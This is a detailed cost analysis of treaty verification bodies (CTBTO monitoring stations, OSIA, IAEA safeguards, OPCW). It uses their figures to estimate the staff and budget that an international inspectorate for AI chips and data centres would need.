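At the end of 2025, the local operators of 151 stations had contracts with the Commission for testing or operation. By that year, 141 stations were following a standard operation and maintenance plan, which CTBTO says helps keep costs reasonable.

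The average running cost is probably below $500,000 per station per year. The whole organisation's purchases and contracts came to $96.0 million in 2025. Subtracting the Capital Investment Fund's $23.5 million leaves about $72 million, or $480,000 for each station under contract. The $50 million in the 1997 forecast, divided among the 201 planned stations other than the auxiliary seismic ones and doubled for inflation, gives about $500,000 per station. Both are upper estimates, because the money also had to cover software, communications and inspection equipment. Costs would vary by station type, since a radionuclide station has more equipment to service than a seismometer in a borehole.

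The stations constantly need repairs. In 2025 the Commission maintained or supported over 130 stations, remotely or on site, and handled 381 shipments, 350 of them to 63 countries that host stations or laboratories. It made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. Whenever Commission staff visit a station, they also train the local operators to fix more problems themselves.

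Certified stations do not always work. In 2024, infrasound stations delivered 98 per cent of their data and radionuclide particle detectors 96 per cent, but hydroacoustic stations delivered only 85 per cent and auxiliary seismic stations 84 per cent.

### HA8 and the cost of working underwater

Eleven hydroacoustic stations can cover the oceans because one layer of seawater carries sound for thousands of kilometres. The hydrophones hang in this layer, often far from land, and a cable brings their signals ashore. According to *The CTBTO Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years*, the treaty's negotiators preferred cables to independent buoys that would send only occasional summaries, because cables would provide better data and cost less to run, although they would cost more to build.

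The construction cost comes from working at sea. At Wake Island, the two cables each ran about 100 kilometres through water up to 5,000 metres deep. The Commission planned to lay them in mid-2006, but its ship was still being used for reconstruction after Hurricane Katrina. After the Commission found another ship, a typhoon closed the island for months. The team finished in February 2007, more than three years after the first site survey.

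Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz expect the underwater hydrophones to last more than 25 to 30 years and the cable well over 40 (*Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*). The main danger is sudden damage from fishing, anchors or underwater landslides. The Commission therefore sends divers to inspect the cable near the shore every few years and leaves the deep-water parts alone until they fail. Replacement is so expensive that the Commission wants to keep the existing equipment in use for as long as possible (Haralabus, Stanley and Zampolli, *The sustainment of the IMS Hydrophone Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT*).

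But a failure can last for years, as it did at HA8, a station on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. HA8 has three hydrophones north of the island and three south of it. In March 2014 the northern cable broke 189 kilometres from shore, at a depth of more than 1.5 kilometres, cutting power to the northern hydrophones. The US Navy surveyed the seabed to find out whether repair or replacement was possible, according to the US Department of Defense.

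The repair took place in 2026. A specialised cable ship loaded in Singapore and sailed to the break, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. The crew lowered a hook to cut the cable and bring up the end attached to the hydrophones. Nobody knew whether the hydrophones still worked after 12 years without power, but they did. The crew then recovered the other end, spliced in a new section of cable, and restored the flow of data on 17 June.

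The operation took more than a month at sea and on shore. The United States and the United Kingdom were its main supporters, with help from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia. The Commission does not give a price in its account, but says the operation avoided the cost of a full rebuild, which in Chile was over $20 million. That saving depended on the hydrophones surviving. The Commission also went without data from half of HA8 for 12 years, although the station counted as certified throughout.

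The other hydrophone stations are ageing too. CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026) puts their median age at 20 years and the oldest at 26. The Commission invited companies to Vienna in September to discuss repairs and a new generation of hydrophones. It is also testing underwater connectors that would let a robot replace one failed part without replacing all three hydrophones.

### What host countries pay

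The Commission's accounts leave out most of the cost of the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network. Under the treaty, each host country pays to operate, maintain and secure its own auxiliary stations. The Commission pays only for sending their data to Vienna and proving that nobody has altered it, which usually means supplying a computer and a backup power supply.

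Hosts' total spending is uncertain but could be substantial. If an auxiliary seismic station cost an average of $100,000 a year, for example, the hosts of the 110 certified ones would together pay $11 million, about 7 per cent of the Commission's budget. Some hosts also pay towards other types of station, as the Commission had certified 183 of these by the end of 2025 but had contracts with only 151 stations.

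This arrangement works best where a station belongs to a larger earthquake network that already has engineers and spare parts. Sundod, Pereira and colleagues (2026) point out that many hosts have limited resources and ageing equipment. When a poorer country cannot afford repairs, the station may stay out of action until a donor pays for them. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) reports that Italian and EU money restored data from two Indonesian stations that year. Indonesia also uses the data for tsunami warnings.

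Donations can pay for repairs to individual stations, but they are a poor basis for planning. The EU has given the Commission more than €36 million since 2006, or less than €2 million a year, and that money also paid for training, data analysis and inspection equipment (EU, 2026).

### The replacement bill

The Commission built much of the network within a few years, so many stations are wearing out at about the same time. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy*, classify 36 per cent of stations as due for recapitalization (replacement or rebuilding at the end of their working lives). Another 9 per cent need major improvements. If the 36 per cent applies to certified stations, about 105 are due for recapitalization.

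In 2025 the Commission worked on 62 recapitalization projects and completed 13. At that rate it would take about eight years to recapitalize the stations already due, and others would continue to age in the meantime. Some projects replace only part of a station.

The Commission has managed so far by keeping reliable equipment in use beyond its planned life and replacing the parts most likely to fail. This saves money for a time, but manufacturers stop making spare parts and old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) calls the backlog of overdue replacements "technical debt". Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar advise against waiting for equipment to fail, which makes sense for stations outside the deep ocean because engineers can reach most of them without a cable ship.

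In 2023 the secretariat proposed tackling the problem in two stages, with urgent work in 2024 and 2025 followed by a long-term strategy. *Building the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, by Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco, lists the papers the secretariat then gave member states. These set out its technical method in February 2024, the network's long-term needs that August, and several financial scenarios between September 2024 and January 2025. The scenarios cover 20 years from 2026 and use the expected life and average cost of each part of a station. The secretariat plans to update the strategy every six years.

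Perez Campos and Grobbelaar concluded that there was a "critical funding gap", but did not give its size. Replacing $558 million of equipment over 20 years would cost roughly $28 million a year at the original prices. If those prices have risen by half, in line with American consumer prices since 2008, the cost would be about $42 million a year. The Capital Investment Fund spent $23.5 million in 2025, some of it on new stations, so the shortfall could be from $4 million to $18 million a year. The true figure could be lower, because some cables and buildings will last longer than 20 years, or higher, because so many replacements are already due.

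Member states have put $9.9 million of the surplus from 2022 and 2023 towards the shortfall. By this estimate, that would cover it for between six months and a little over two years. They also agreed to use any further savings for station upkeep and training, according to *Philippines calls on states to uphold moratorium on nuclear weapons testing* (2025).

During 2025 the secretariat gave members detailed options and costs for the second stage, including for the auxiliary seismic stations. Members were still discussing the options in May 2026. The EU wanted an adequately funded strategy and warned that the backlog was growing. The G-77 and China (2026), speaking for developing countries, accepted that the stations needed long-term upkeep but wanted price increases in the budget kept to a minimum. They also wanted any strategy to include training, arguing that this could save money later.

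The budget freeze leaves little room for either. The proposal for 2027 assumes prices will rise 2.2 per cent, so the Commission would lose about $3 million of purchasing power in a year. Members had not agreed on the proposal by June, when the EU (2026) asked the secretariat to explain its contingency plans for unpaid contributions.

Losing a few stations would not necessarily stop the network from detecting a test. Pérez Campos compares how precisely the network located North Korea's six explosions. In 2006, with 180 stations and laboratories installed, it located the first to within an area of 880 square kilometres, less than the 1,000 that an on-site inspection can cover. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 were of similar strength. The Commission installed 15 more facilities between them, but the area hardly changed, from 181 to 193 square kilometres.

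North Korea always used the same site, though, and smaller explosions in less well-covered regions would be harder to locate. According to Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, the two main risks of delay are that the data centre misses important events altogether and that it locates fewer events to within 1,000 square kilometres. Neither seems to have become a serious problem yet. The EU noted that data supply remained high in the first half of 2026, which may make it easier for members to put off paying for replacements.

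## The two organisations compared on the same basis

In 2025 dollars, OSIA's annual budget was about $105 million in both 1989 and 1995. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's is $139 million to $149 million, depending on the exchange rate. These similar budgets paid for very different work, and neither body is a close model for an international inspectorate that counts items. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer model because it checks declared stocks of nuclear material. Its inspection department spends about $160,000 a year per facility, less than a quarter of what OSIA spent per missile site in 1989.

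### Adjusting for inflation

The official US consumer price index, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, averaged 124.0 in 1989 and about 322 in 2025. The conversion factor for 1989 is therefore:

322 ÷ 124.0 = 2.60

The table applies the factor for each year to the main figures.

| Figure | Dollars of the time | Factor | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSIA running costs, fiscal 1989 | $40 million | 2.60 | $104 million |
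| One short-notice INF visit, 1990 | $60,000–$95,000 | 2.46 | $148,000–$234,000 |
| One year at one factory gate, 1990 | $10 million | 2.46 | $25 million |
| OSIA budget, 1995 (inferred) | $50 million | 2.11 | $106 million |
| Pay of OSIA's military staff, 1995 | $30 million | 2.11 | $63 million |

The consumer price index tracks what households buy, while an inspectorate spends mostly on labour and travel. Adjusting for prices across the whole US economy, which have risen more slowly since 1989, would lower the OSIA figures by roughly a tenth. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the 1995 budget itself.

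### Staff, sites and spending

The Commission's official budget for 2025 gives these averages:

$139.3 million ÷ 325 staff = about $429,000 per staff member

$139.3 million ÷ 301 installed stations = about $463,000 per station

Both include everything else the organisation does. At market exchange rates they rise to $458,000 and $495,000.

OSIA's site count for 1989 combines the 117 Soviet sites it inspected and the 31 American sites where it escorted Soviet teams. By 1995 the agency served so many treaties that a single count of sites would mean little. The IAEA row gives 2023 figures for only the safeguards department, which carries out the inspections.

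| Organisation | Staff | Yearly spending, 2025 dollars | Per staff member | Sites or stations | Per site or station | Staff in support work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSIA, 1989 | 200 | $104 million | $520,000 | 148 | $703,000 | Unknown |
| OSIA, 1989, with military pay | 200 | $123 million | $615,000 | 148 | $831,000 | Unknown |
| OSIA, 1995 | 600–840 | $106 million | $126,000–$176,000 | No useful count | – | Unknown |
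| OSIA, 1995, with military pay | 600–840 | $169 million | $201,000–$282,000 | No useful count | – | Unknown |
| CTBTO, 2025, official budget | 325 | $139 million | $429,000 | 301 | $463,000 | 33% |
| CTBTO, 2025, market rates | 325 | $149 million | $458,000 | 301 | $495,000 | 33% |
| IAEA safeguards, 2023 | 848 | $217 million | $256,000 | 1,367 | $159,000 | Mostly outside the department |

The military pay added for 1995 is the former director's estimate. Nobody seems to have made one for 1989. If 60 per cent of the staff (120 people) were military then, as estimated for the mid-1990s, and each cost the $71,000 a year derived from GAO's CFE figures, military pay adds about $8.5 million, or about $19 million in 2025 dollars.

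### Why the rows are not equivalent

The OSIA rows cover only the American half of the INF inspection system, so the whole system cost more, perhaps twice as much if Moscow spent as much as Washington. An international body would inspect both sides, but each host would still have to provide its own escorts. The Commission already works for 187 states, and its budget is close to the full cost they share.

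OSIA also had several jobs, and taking its CFE and nuclear-testing work out of the inferred 1995 budget leaves about $78 million in 2025 dollars for INF, START and everything else. Similarly, leaving out the roughly $11 million a year the Commission spends on staying ready for on-site inspections lowers its cost per station from $495,000 to about $460,000. But host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, and if that costs them $100,000 per station, as in the earlier illustration, including it cancels the reduction almost exactly.

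Intelligence is much harder to adjust for. Krass writes that it counted as a "free good" for arms control during the Cold War. His rough upper estimate of arms control's share of the cost is $2.1 billion a year in 2025 dollars, about 20 times OSIA's budget. The table leaves this out because little of it was an extra cost of the treaties. However, an international inspectorate has no satellites of its own and must buy images or rely on what its members choose to share.

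Spending per staff member is also a poor guide to what people cost, because contracts raise the Commission's figure and OSIA's leaves out the pay of its military staff. The cost of employing one person varies much less. At the Commission it is about $190,000 a year, including travel and other internal costs. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts pay and benefits at 74 per cent of the agency's operating budget. If the same share applies to safeguards, each safeguards employee costs about $189,000 a year. GAO's figure for American military and civilian staff in the early 1990s was $71,000 per person, or about $158,000 in 2025 dollars.

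### What nuclear safeguards cost

Under safeguards agreements, states declare their nuclear material and the IAEA checks that nobody has diverted it to weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find, measure some of the material and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also leave seals and cameras so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved or opened anything.

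In 2023, according to the IAEA, the department had 848 staff and €190 million, of which €28 million was in voluntary contributions on top of the regular budget. That is $217 million in 2025 dollars, using an average 2023 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro. The staff carried out 3,136 verifications at 1,367 facilities and other locations, and spent 14,302 days in the field. Dividing the department's entire spending by each of these gives:

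- $159,000 per facility or other location
- $69,000 per verification
- about $15,200 per day in the field

The following year was almost the same, with more than 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 places, as the IAEA reported.

An INF visit cost two to three times as much as a safeguards verification, even though the INF figure covers only the team and its travel, while the safeguards figure includes laboratories, analysts and managers. Most of the difference comes from the size of the visit. An INF team of ten people away for a week used 70 person-days, while a safeguards verification takes an average of 4.6 days in the field, presumably one or two inspectors for a few days.

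Equipment makes these small visits possible. In 2023 the department maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and monitored 165 facilities remotely. One year of portal monitoring at Votkinsk cost about as much as safeguards at 150 facilities. However, cameras and seals work better on material that stays in place than on missiles leaving a factory.

Only about a third of the safeguards staff are inspectors (about 275 of 870, according to the IAEA Bulletin, 2022). The 14,302 field days average 52 a year per inspector. Inspectors spend much of the rest of their time planning visits and assessing results. Their colleagues analyse samples and satellite images (the department acquired 1,768 commercial images in 2023), maintain instruments and check states' reports.

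Many of them also look for nuclear activities that a state has not declared, which is much harder than checking what it has declared. For 2023 the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 74 states, but for another 107 it could conclude this only about the declared material. An inspectorate that only had to confirm declarations might need fewer analysts per inspector.

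The cost of a day of inspection seems to have changed little in three decades. In 1994 the department had about $70 million and carried out about 9,500 person-days of inspection. Adjusted for inflation by a factor of 2.17, that is $152 million in 2025 dollars, or $16,000 per person-day, compared with $15,200 in 2023. The figures are close partly by chance, because the 2023 count of field days probably includes travel and rest, which the older count did not, and the $70 million may exclude voluntary contributions. Still, cameras, remote monitoring and better computers have not made a day of inspection much cheaper.

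### Costs outside the safeguards budget

The regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 is €171.4 million, or about $200 million at the July 2025 exchange rate. It is unchanged from 2025 because member states turned down a 3.8 per cent increase for inflation. The agency lists another €40.2 million of verification work and €11.1 million of investment that the regular budget does not fund. The regular budget therefore covers 77 per cent of what the agency says verification needs.

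Krass found that funding for IAEA safeguards had been essentially level since 1984, although the number of facilities and the amount of nuclear material kept growing. The agency funds inspections first. Its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while new instruments and methods depend heavily on donations, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The paper lists 17 top priorities that need outside support, including ways to inspect enrichment plants more efficiently and to track casks of nuclear material without an inspector present.

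The IAEA's safeguards budget also leaves out most of the agency's central administration, which the Commission's budget includes. The IAEA plans to spend €94.6 million on policy, management and administration in 2026. Nuclear verification accounts for half of the spending on its other programmes, so a fair share of the administration is also half, or €47 million. Including it raises the cost of safeguards by 28 per cent, from $159,000 to about $200,000 per facility.

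Yearly budgets also understate the cost of long-serving staff. The IAEA pays for its retired officials' health insurance as the bills arrive and has set nothing aside for future ones. At the end of 2023, the agency as a whole owed an estimated €409 million for this, almost as much as its regular budget for a year. OSIA's military staff also earned pensions and medical care that came out of other budgets.

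### Chemical weapons inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to ordinary chemical plants to confirm what the plants make. It has a budget of €83 million (about $97 million) and roughly 500 staff. That is about $190,000 per staff member, somewhat less than at the safeguards department.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made about 240 routine industry inspections a year before the pandemic. Dividing its whole annual budget by that number gives about $400,000 per inspection. This is far too high, because the budget also paid for monitoring states as they destroyed their chemical weapons and for investigating reports of chemical weapons use. The figure is still a useful upper limit on the cost per inspection for a body that sends small teams into privately owned plants with trade secrets.

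### How each kind of cost grows

The labour that inspections need in a year depends on three numbers:

person-days = sites × visits per site × person-days per visit

Excluding preparation, IAEA safeguards visits in 2023 took about 14,300 person-days (1,367 facilities × 2.29 visits per facility × 4.56 person-days per visit). In the first years of the INF Treaty, the 20 American quota visits a year to 117 Soviet sites took about 1,400 person-days a year (117 sites × 0.17 visits per site × 70 person-days per visit). The IAEA sends one or two people to an average facility more than twice a year, while OSIA sent ten people to a site about once every six years, but both work out to 10 to 12 person-days per site a year. OSIA's higher spending per site came from missile destruction, portal monitoring, military flights and escorts rather than from the quota visits.

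Doubling the number of sites doubles the labour only if inspectors visit each one as often as before, and they may not need to. Suppose a tenth of all sites are breaking the rules and an inspector who visits one always notices. The chance that *n* randomly chosen visits all miss is 0.9^*n*, which falls to just under 10 per cent after 22 visits, whether there are 500 sites or 5,000. But if only one site is cheating, inspectors must visit 90 per cent of all sites for the same chance of finding it. Inspections are therefore far more expensive if a treaty requires catching a single violation rather than detecting widespread cheating.

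The IAEA also treats states differently. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff estimate the time a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. They sort the routes into those taking up to two years, two to five years, and more than five years. The agency checks the quickest routes and the most sensitive materials most often and most intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell, which suited the safeguards department because it had to work within its existing resources.

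A detection network grows with the area it covers and the smallest event it must detect. If a station can pick up a certain explosion from 3,000 kilometres away, it covers about 28 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is 510 million, and locating an explosion takes at least three stations, so an ideal network needs:

3 × 510 ÷ 28 = about 55 stations

If stations can detect a weaker explosion only within 1,500 kilometres, each station covers a quarter of the area and the network needs about 220. Noise, geology and the shape of the continents change the number a real network needs, but halving the range still roughly quadruples it.

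The CTBTO's workload depends little on how many countries have joined the test ban. A new member adds some training and diplomacy but no stations, and the network also covers countries outside the treaty. Under IAEA safeguards, a new member can add a lot of work or almost none. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had a simplified version meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, so most of the visits went to the other 90.

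## What an AI compute inspectorate would have to inspect

An inspectorate that checked only the largest known AI data centres would have about 100 sites to visit. If a treaty also covered small clusters, it could have tens of thousands. Companies sell about ten million AI chips a year, too many for inspectors to check every one. But about 300 random checks at a site would probably reveal whether 1 per cent of its chips were missing. Several research groups have described how international verification could work, but none seems to have published a budget for it.

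### What owners would declare

One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

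The limit is low because even a small cluster can do a lot of training if it runs for long enough. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so reaching the banned amount would take:

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

The same chips would pass the lower level in about two weeks, so the limit on cluster size would not prevent every run that needs approval.

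To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know each chip's model, serial number, owner and location, and which plants make new ones. Relatively few organisations could provide most of this information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a treaty that limited how companies use chips would need declarations from users as well as owners.

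The INF parties updated their lists every six months, which would be too slow for AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Owners would have to report new chips as they installed them, and a baseline inspection could be out of date within weeks.

The inspectorate would have four main tasks, each similar to work under an earlier treaty.

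| Task | Closest precedent | What determines the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared chips at data centres | OSIA's quota inspections | Number of sites and visits |
| Recording new chips at the plants that make them | Portal monitoring | Number of plants |
| Running seals and sensors in data centres | The CTBTO's station network | Number of devices and how long they last |
| Visiting suspected undeclared sites | Challenge inspections | Number of suspicions, and the cost of staying ready |

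### Inside a declared data centre

A routine inspection could begin as an INF visit did, with the host giving the team a count and a floor plan. The team would count the racks, compare some serial numbers with the declaration, check the power and network capacity, and examine any seals or sensors from earlier visits. Counting racks is manageable even at a large site, since 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks at 72 chips per rack, the capacity of Nvidia's most common current system according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data.

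Inspectors could check serial numbers by random sampling. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are missing. Each check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the gap is:

0.99^300 = 0.049

The team therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If two inspectors spent five minutes on each check, 300 checks would take them 25 hours. Three pairs working at once would take a little over eight hours.

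Inspectors would have to spread these checks across the whole site. Checking every chip in four racks, 288 in all, would be quicker, but if the missing chips came from 14 whole racks, four racks chosen at random would have only a 4 per cent chance of including one of those 14. Counting all the racks would also guard against this.

The same 300 checks would detect a 1 per cent gap among a million chips, but that gap would be 10,000 chips, almost enough to fill a smaller data centre. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 12,400 chips at an xAI site in Atlanta. Detecting a gap of 1,000 chips in a million would take about 3,000 checks. A treaty should therefore define the smallest gap inspectors must be able to detect as a number of chips. If it used a percentage, the largest sites could lose the most chips unnoticed.

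Power capacity provides a separate check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre estimates uses the relationship between chips and power, and inspectors could do the same. A Nvidia B200 chip is rated at 1,200 watts, and the other computing equipment it needs raises the total to about 1.74 times that. For 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 1,200 watts × 1.74 = 209 megawatts

If the building could supply 400 megawatts to its computing equipment, it would have room for about 90,000 undeclared chips. Small discrepancies would be much harder to detect, because removing 1,000 chips would reduce power use by only 2 megawatts, and data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. Power readings are therefore better for detecting a hidden hall than a few missing racks.

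Network capacity matters because an operator could declare one large cluster as several small ones. Scher and colleagues would count chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. Inspectors would therefore have to check the connections between buildings as well as the chips inside them.

### How many data centres there are

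The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. It generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, so a visit could involve several large buildings. These are the five with the most computing power:

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
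|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

At the start of December 2026, the sites Epoch AI tracks held an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The list is growing partly because Epoch AI is finding more sites. The list had 86 sites in September, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an initial list of 13, all in the United States.

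Most of the known sites are American, with 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. China is clearly undercounted. Globaia's *The Build-out* found only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributed this to the limits of open sources. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an anonymous analysis of a larger Epoch AI dataset, gives the United States 77.6 per cent of computing power and China 10.8 per cent. It leaves out clusters without a confirmed location, so it probably understates China's share too.

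Future inspectors may have to travel more widely. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) tracks proposals for data centres larger than 100 megawatts. North America's share of their planned power fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in the first half of 2026.

### How the threshold changes the number of sites

The number of smaller sites is unknown, but a rough calculation shows how quickly it could rise as their average size falls. The five sites in the table have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the 99 tracked sites have about 17 million. If that is 46 per cent of the world total, another 20 million are elsewhere. The last three rows below show how many sites would hold those 20 million at different average sizes.

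| Sites covered | Number of sites | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest known | 5 | About 13% |
| All those Epoch AI tracks | 99 | About 46% |
| All, if the rest average 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 2,100 | 100% |
| All, if the rest average 1,000 | About 20,000 | 100% |
| All, if the rest average 100 | About 200,000 | 100% |

Given the range in Epoch AI's coverage estimate, the amount elsewhere could be anywhere from 5 million to 40 million H100-equivalents, so the figures in the last three rows could be about four times the true numbers or only half of them. Epoch AI's older database of more than 500 clusters includes smaller ones, but it is probably missing many others.

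Under Scher and colleagues' limit, a single server with eight B200 chips would need monitoring, because it has the computing power of about 20 H100s. Sending inspectors to every such server would be impractical. The draft treaty would instead move chips into monitored facilities, which would reduce the number of sites but require many small owners to give up control of their hardware.

The limit might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about two within two years. This is one reason they propose restricting research into better training methods. Such restrictions would make the inspectorate's job easier but would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

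### New chips and the plants that make them

Companies sold about 7.7 million AI chips in the first nine months of 2025, a rate of about ten million a year, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Nvidia sold 3.3 million of these, Google 2.1 million, Amazon 1.4 million, Huawei 600,000 and AMD 300,000. Epoch AI bases these estimates largely on revenue and analysts' reports. It estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, compared with the 3 million Nvidia reported.

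Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the computing power sold per quarter rose by 43 per cent, but the number of chips sold rose by only 6 per cent because newer chips are more powerful. If this continues, the work of checking serial numbers will grow much more slowly than the industry's computing power.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the total kept tripling every year, the chips sold before a treaty took effect would make up only a ninth of it two years later. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would still have to find these chips, because the danger depends on the amount of unmonitored computing power, not its share of the total.

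New chips are easier to track because inspectors could record them before they leave the plant. One plant makes the processor, others make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies it with data, and an advanced packaging plant joins the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Packaging plants look like the best place for portal monitoring, since inspectors there could record almost every finished chip. There seems to be no reliable public count of the plants that make advanced AI chips and memory, so any estimate of the inspectorate's size has to assume how many there are.

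The methods used at Votkinsk would need to change for chip plants. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, but an AI chip fits in a hand, and ten million chips a year is about 27,000 a day. Inspectors would have to compare a plant's records of materials, rejected parts and finished chips, much as IAEA inspectors check records of nuclear material. They would also add each chip's serial number to a register that inspectors at data centres could use later.

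### Sensors and undeclared sites

Counting chips does not show how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes confirming that declared uses follow the rules from making sure that there are no undeclared uses. It proposes checking use through functions built into the chips and external devices that monitor them.

An inspectorate that relied on such devices would have to install, repair and replace them, as the CTBTO does with its stations. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years, so sensors designed for one generation of chips might not last much longer than the electronics of an underwater listening station. The sensors would also have to be inside the host's data centres, whereas a seismic station can detect an explosion in another country.

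*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that most of the verification methods it examines need years of research. It also finds that inspectors could start checking chip locations immediately if they had access to data centres, and its summary argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Scher and colleagues similarly expect inspectors to need continuous access to the chips at first. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore need more people than one set up after better sensors are available.

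*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Large undeclared data centres would be hard to hide from satellites, because most have visible cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A cluster at Scher and colleagues' limit would use only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home car chargers. Finding one that small would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence from member states.

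A suspicion could lead to a challenge inspection, but the proposals differ on who should be able to order one. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an executive council would have to approve each request. The United States and China would be its only members at first and would decide by consensus, so either could presumably block an inspection on its own territory.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes instead that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. The paper argues that states rarely request a challenge inspection against a country with a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would avoid that problem, but every false alarm could require a visit, so the number of inspectors on standby would depend largely on how sensitive the trigger was.

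### Staff and cost figures in the proposals

Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closest to describing a whole organisation. Its main part would be a network that monitored data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong. The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This shows that international bodies have preferred remote monitoring, but it doesn't show that remote monitoring would save money.

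Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no cost figure for an inspectorate, but they do compare salaries. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap would matter most if inspectors had to judge whether a training run was dangerous. Counting racks and reading serial numbers takes much less specialised knowledge, so an inspectorate that only checked inventories could hire technicians and keep a few AI specialists at headquarters. It would still have to retrain its staff often, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months and inspection procedures to need continuous revision.

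Other researchers have concentrated on methods. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's inspection tools one by one to see what they could offer for AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would have the executive council set the budget, but it does not seem to suggest an amount. For now, estimating the cost means combining the number of sites, chips and plants with what earlier inspectorates spent.

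## Estimating the inspectorate's staff and budget

An inspectorate that visited 300 data centres twice a year, with ten inspectors on each team, would need about 570 staff and $245 million a year in 2025 dollars. Adding resident monitors at chip plants, sensors in data centres and a standby team for challenge inspections would bring the total to roughly 1,000 staff and $440 million a year. The annual budget could be under $200 million with fewer sites, or approach $3 billion with many more.

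### The formula

The labour needed for routine inspections depends on how many sites there are, how often inspectors visit, and how many people go for how long:

person-days = sites × visits a year × team size × days × 2

The 2 allows for preparation, reporting and rest, as the Congressional Budget Office did for INF. Two more steps turn person-days into staff:

inspectors = person-days ÷ working days in a year

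total staff = inspectors ÷ (1 − support share)

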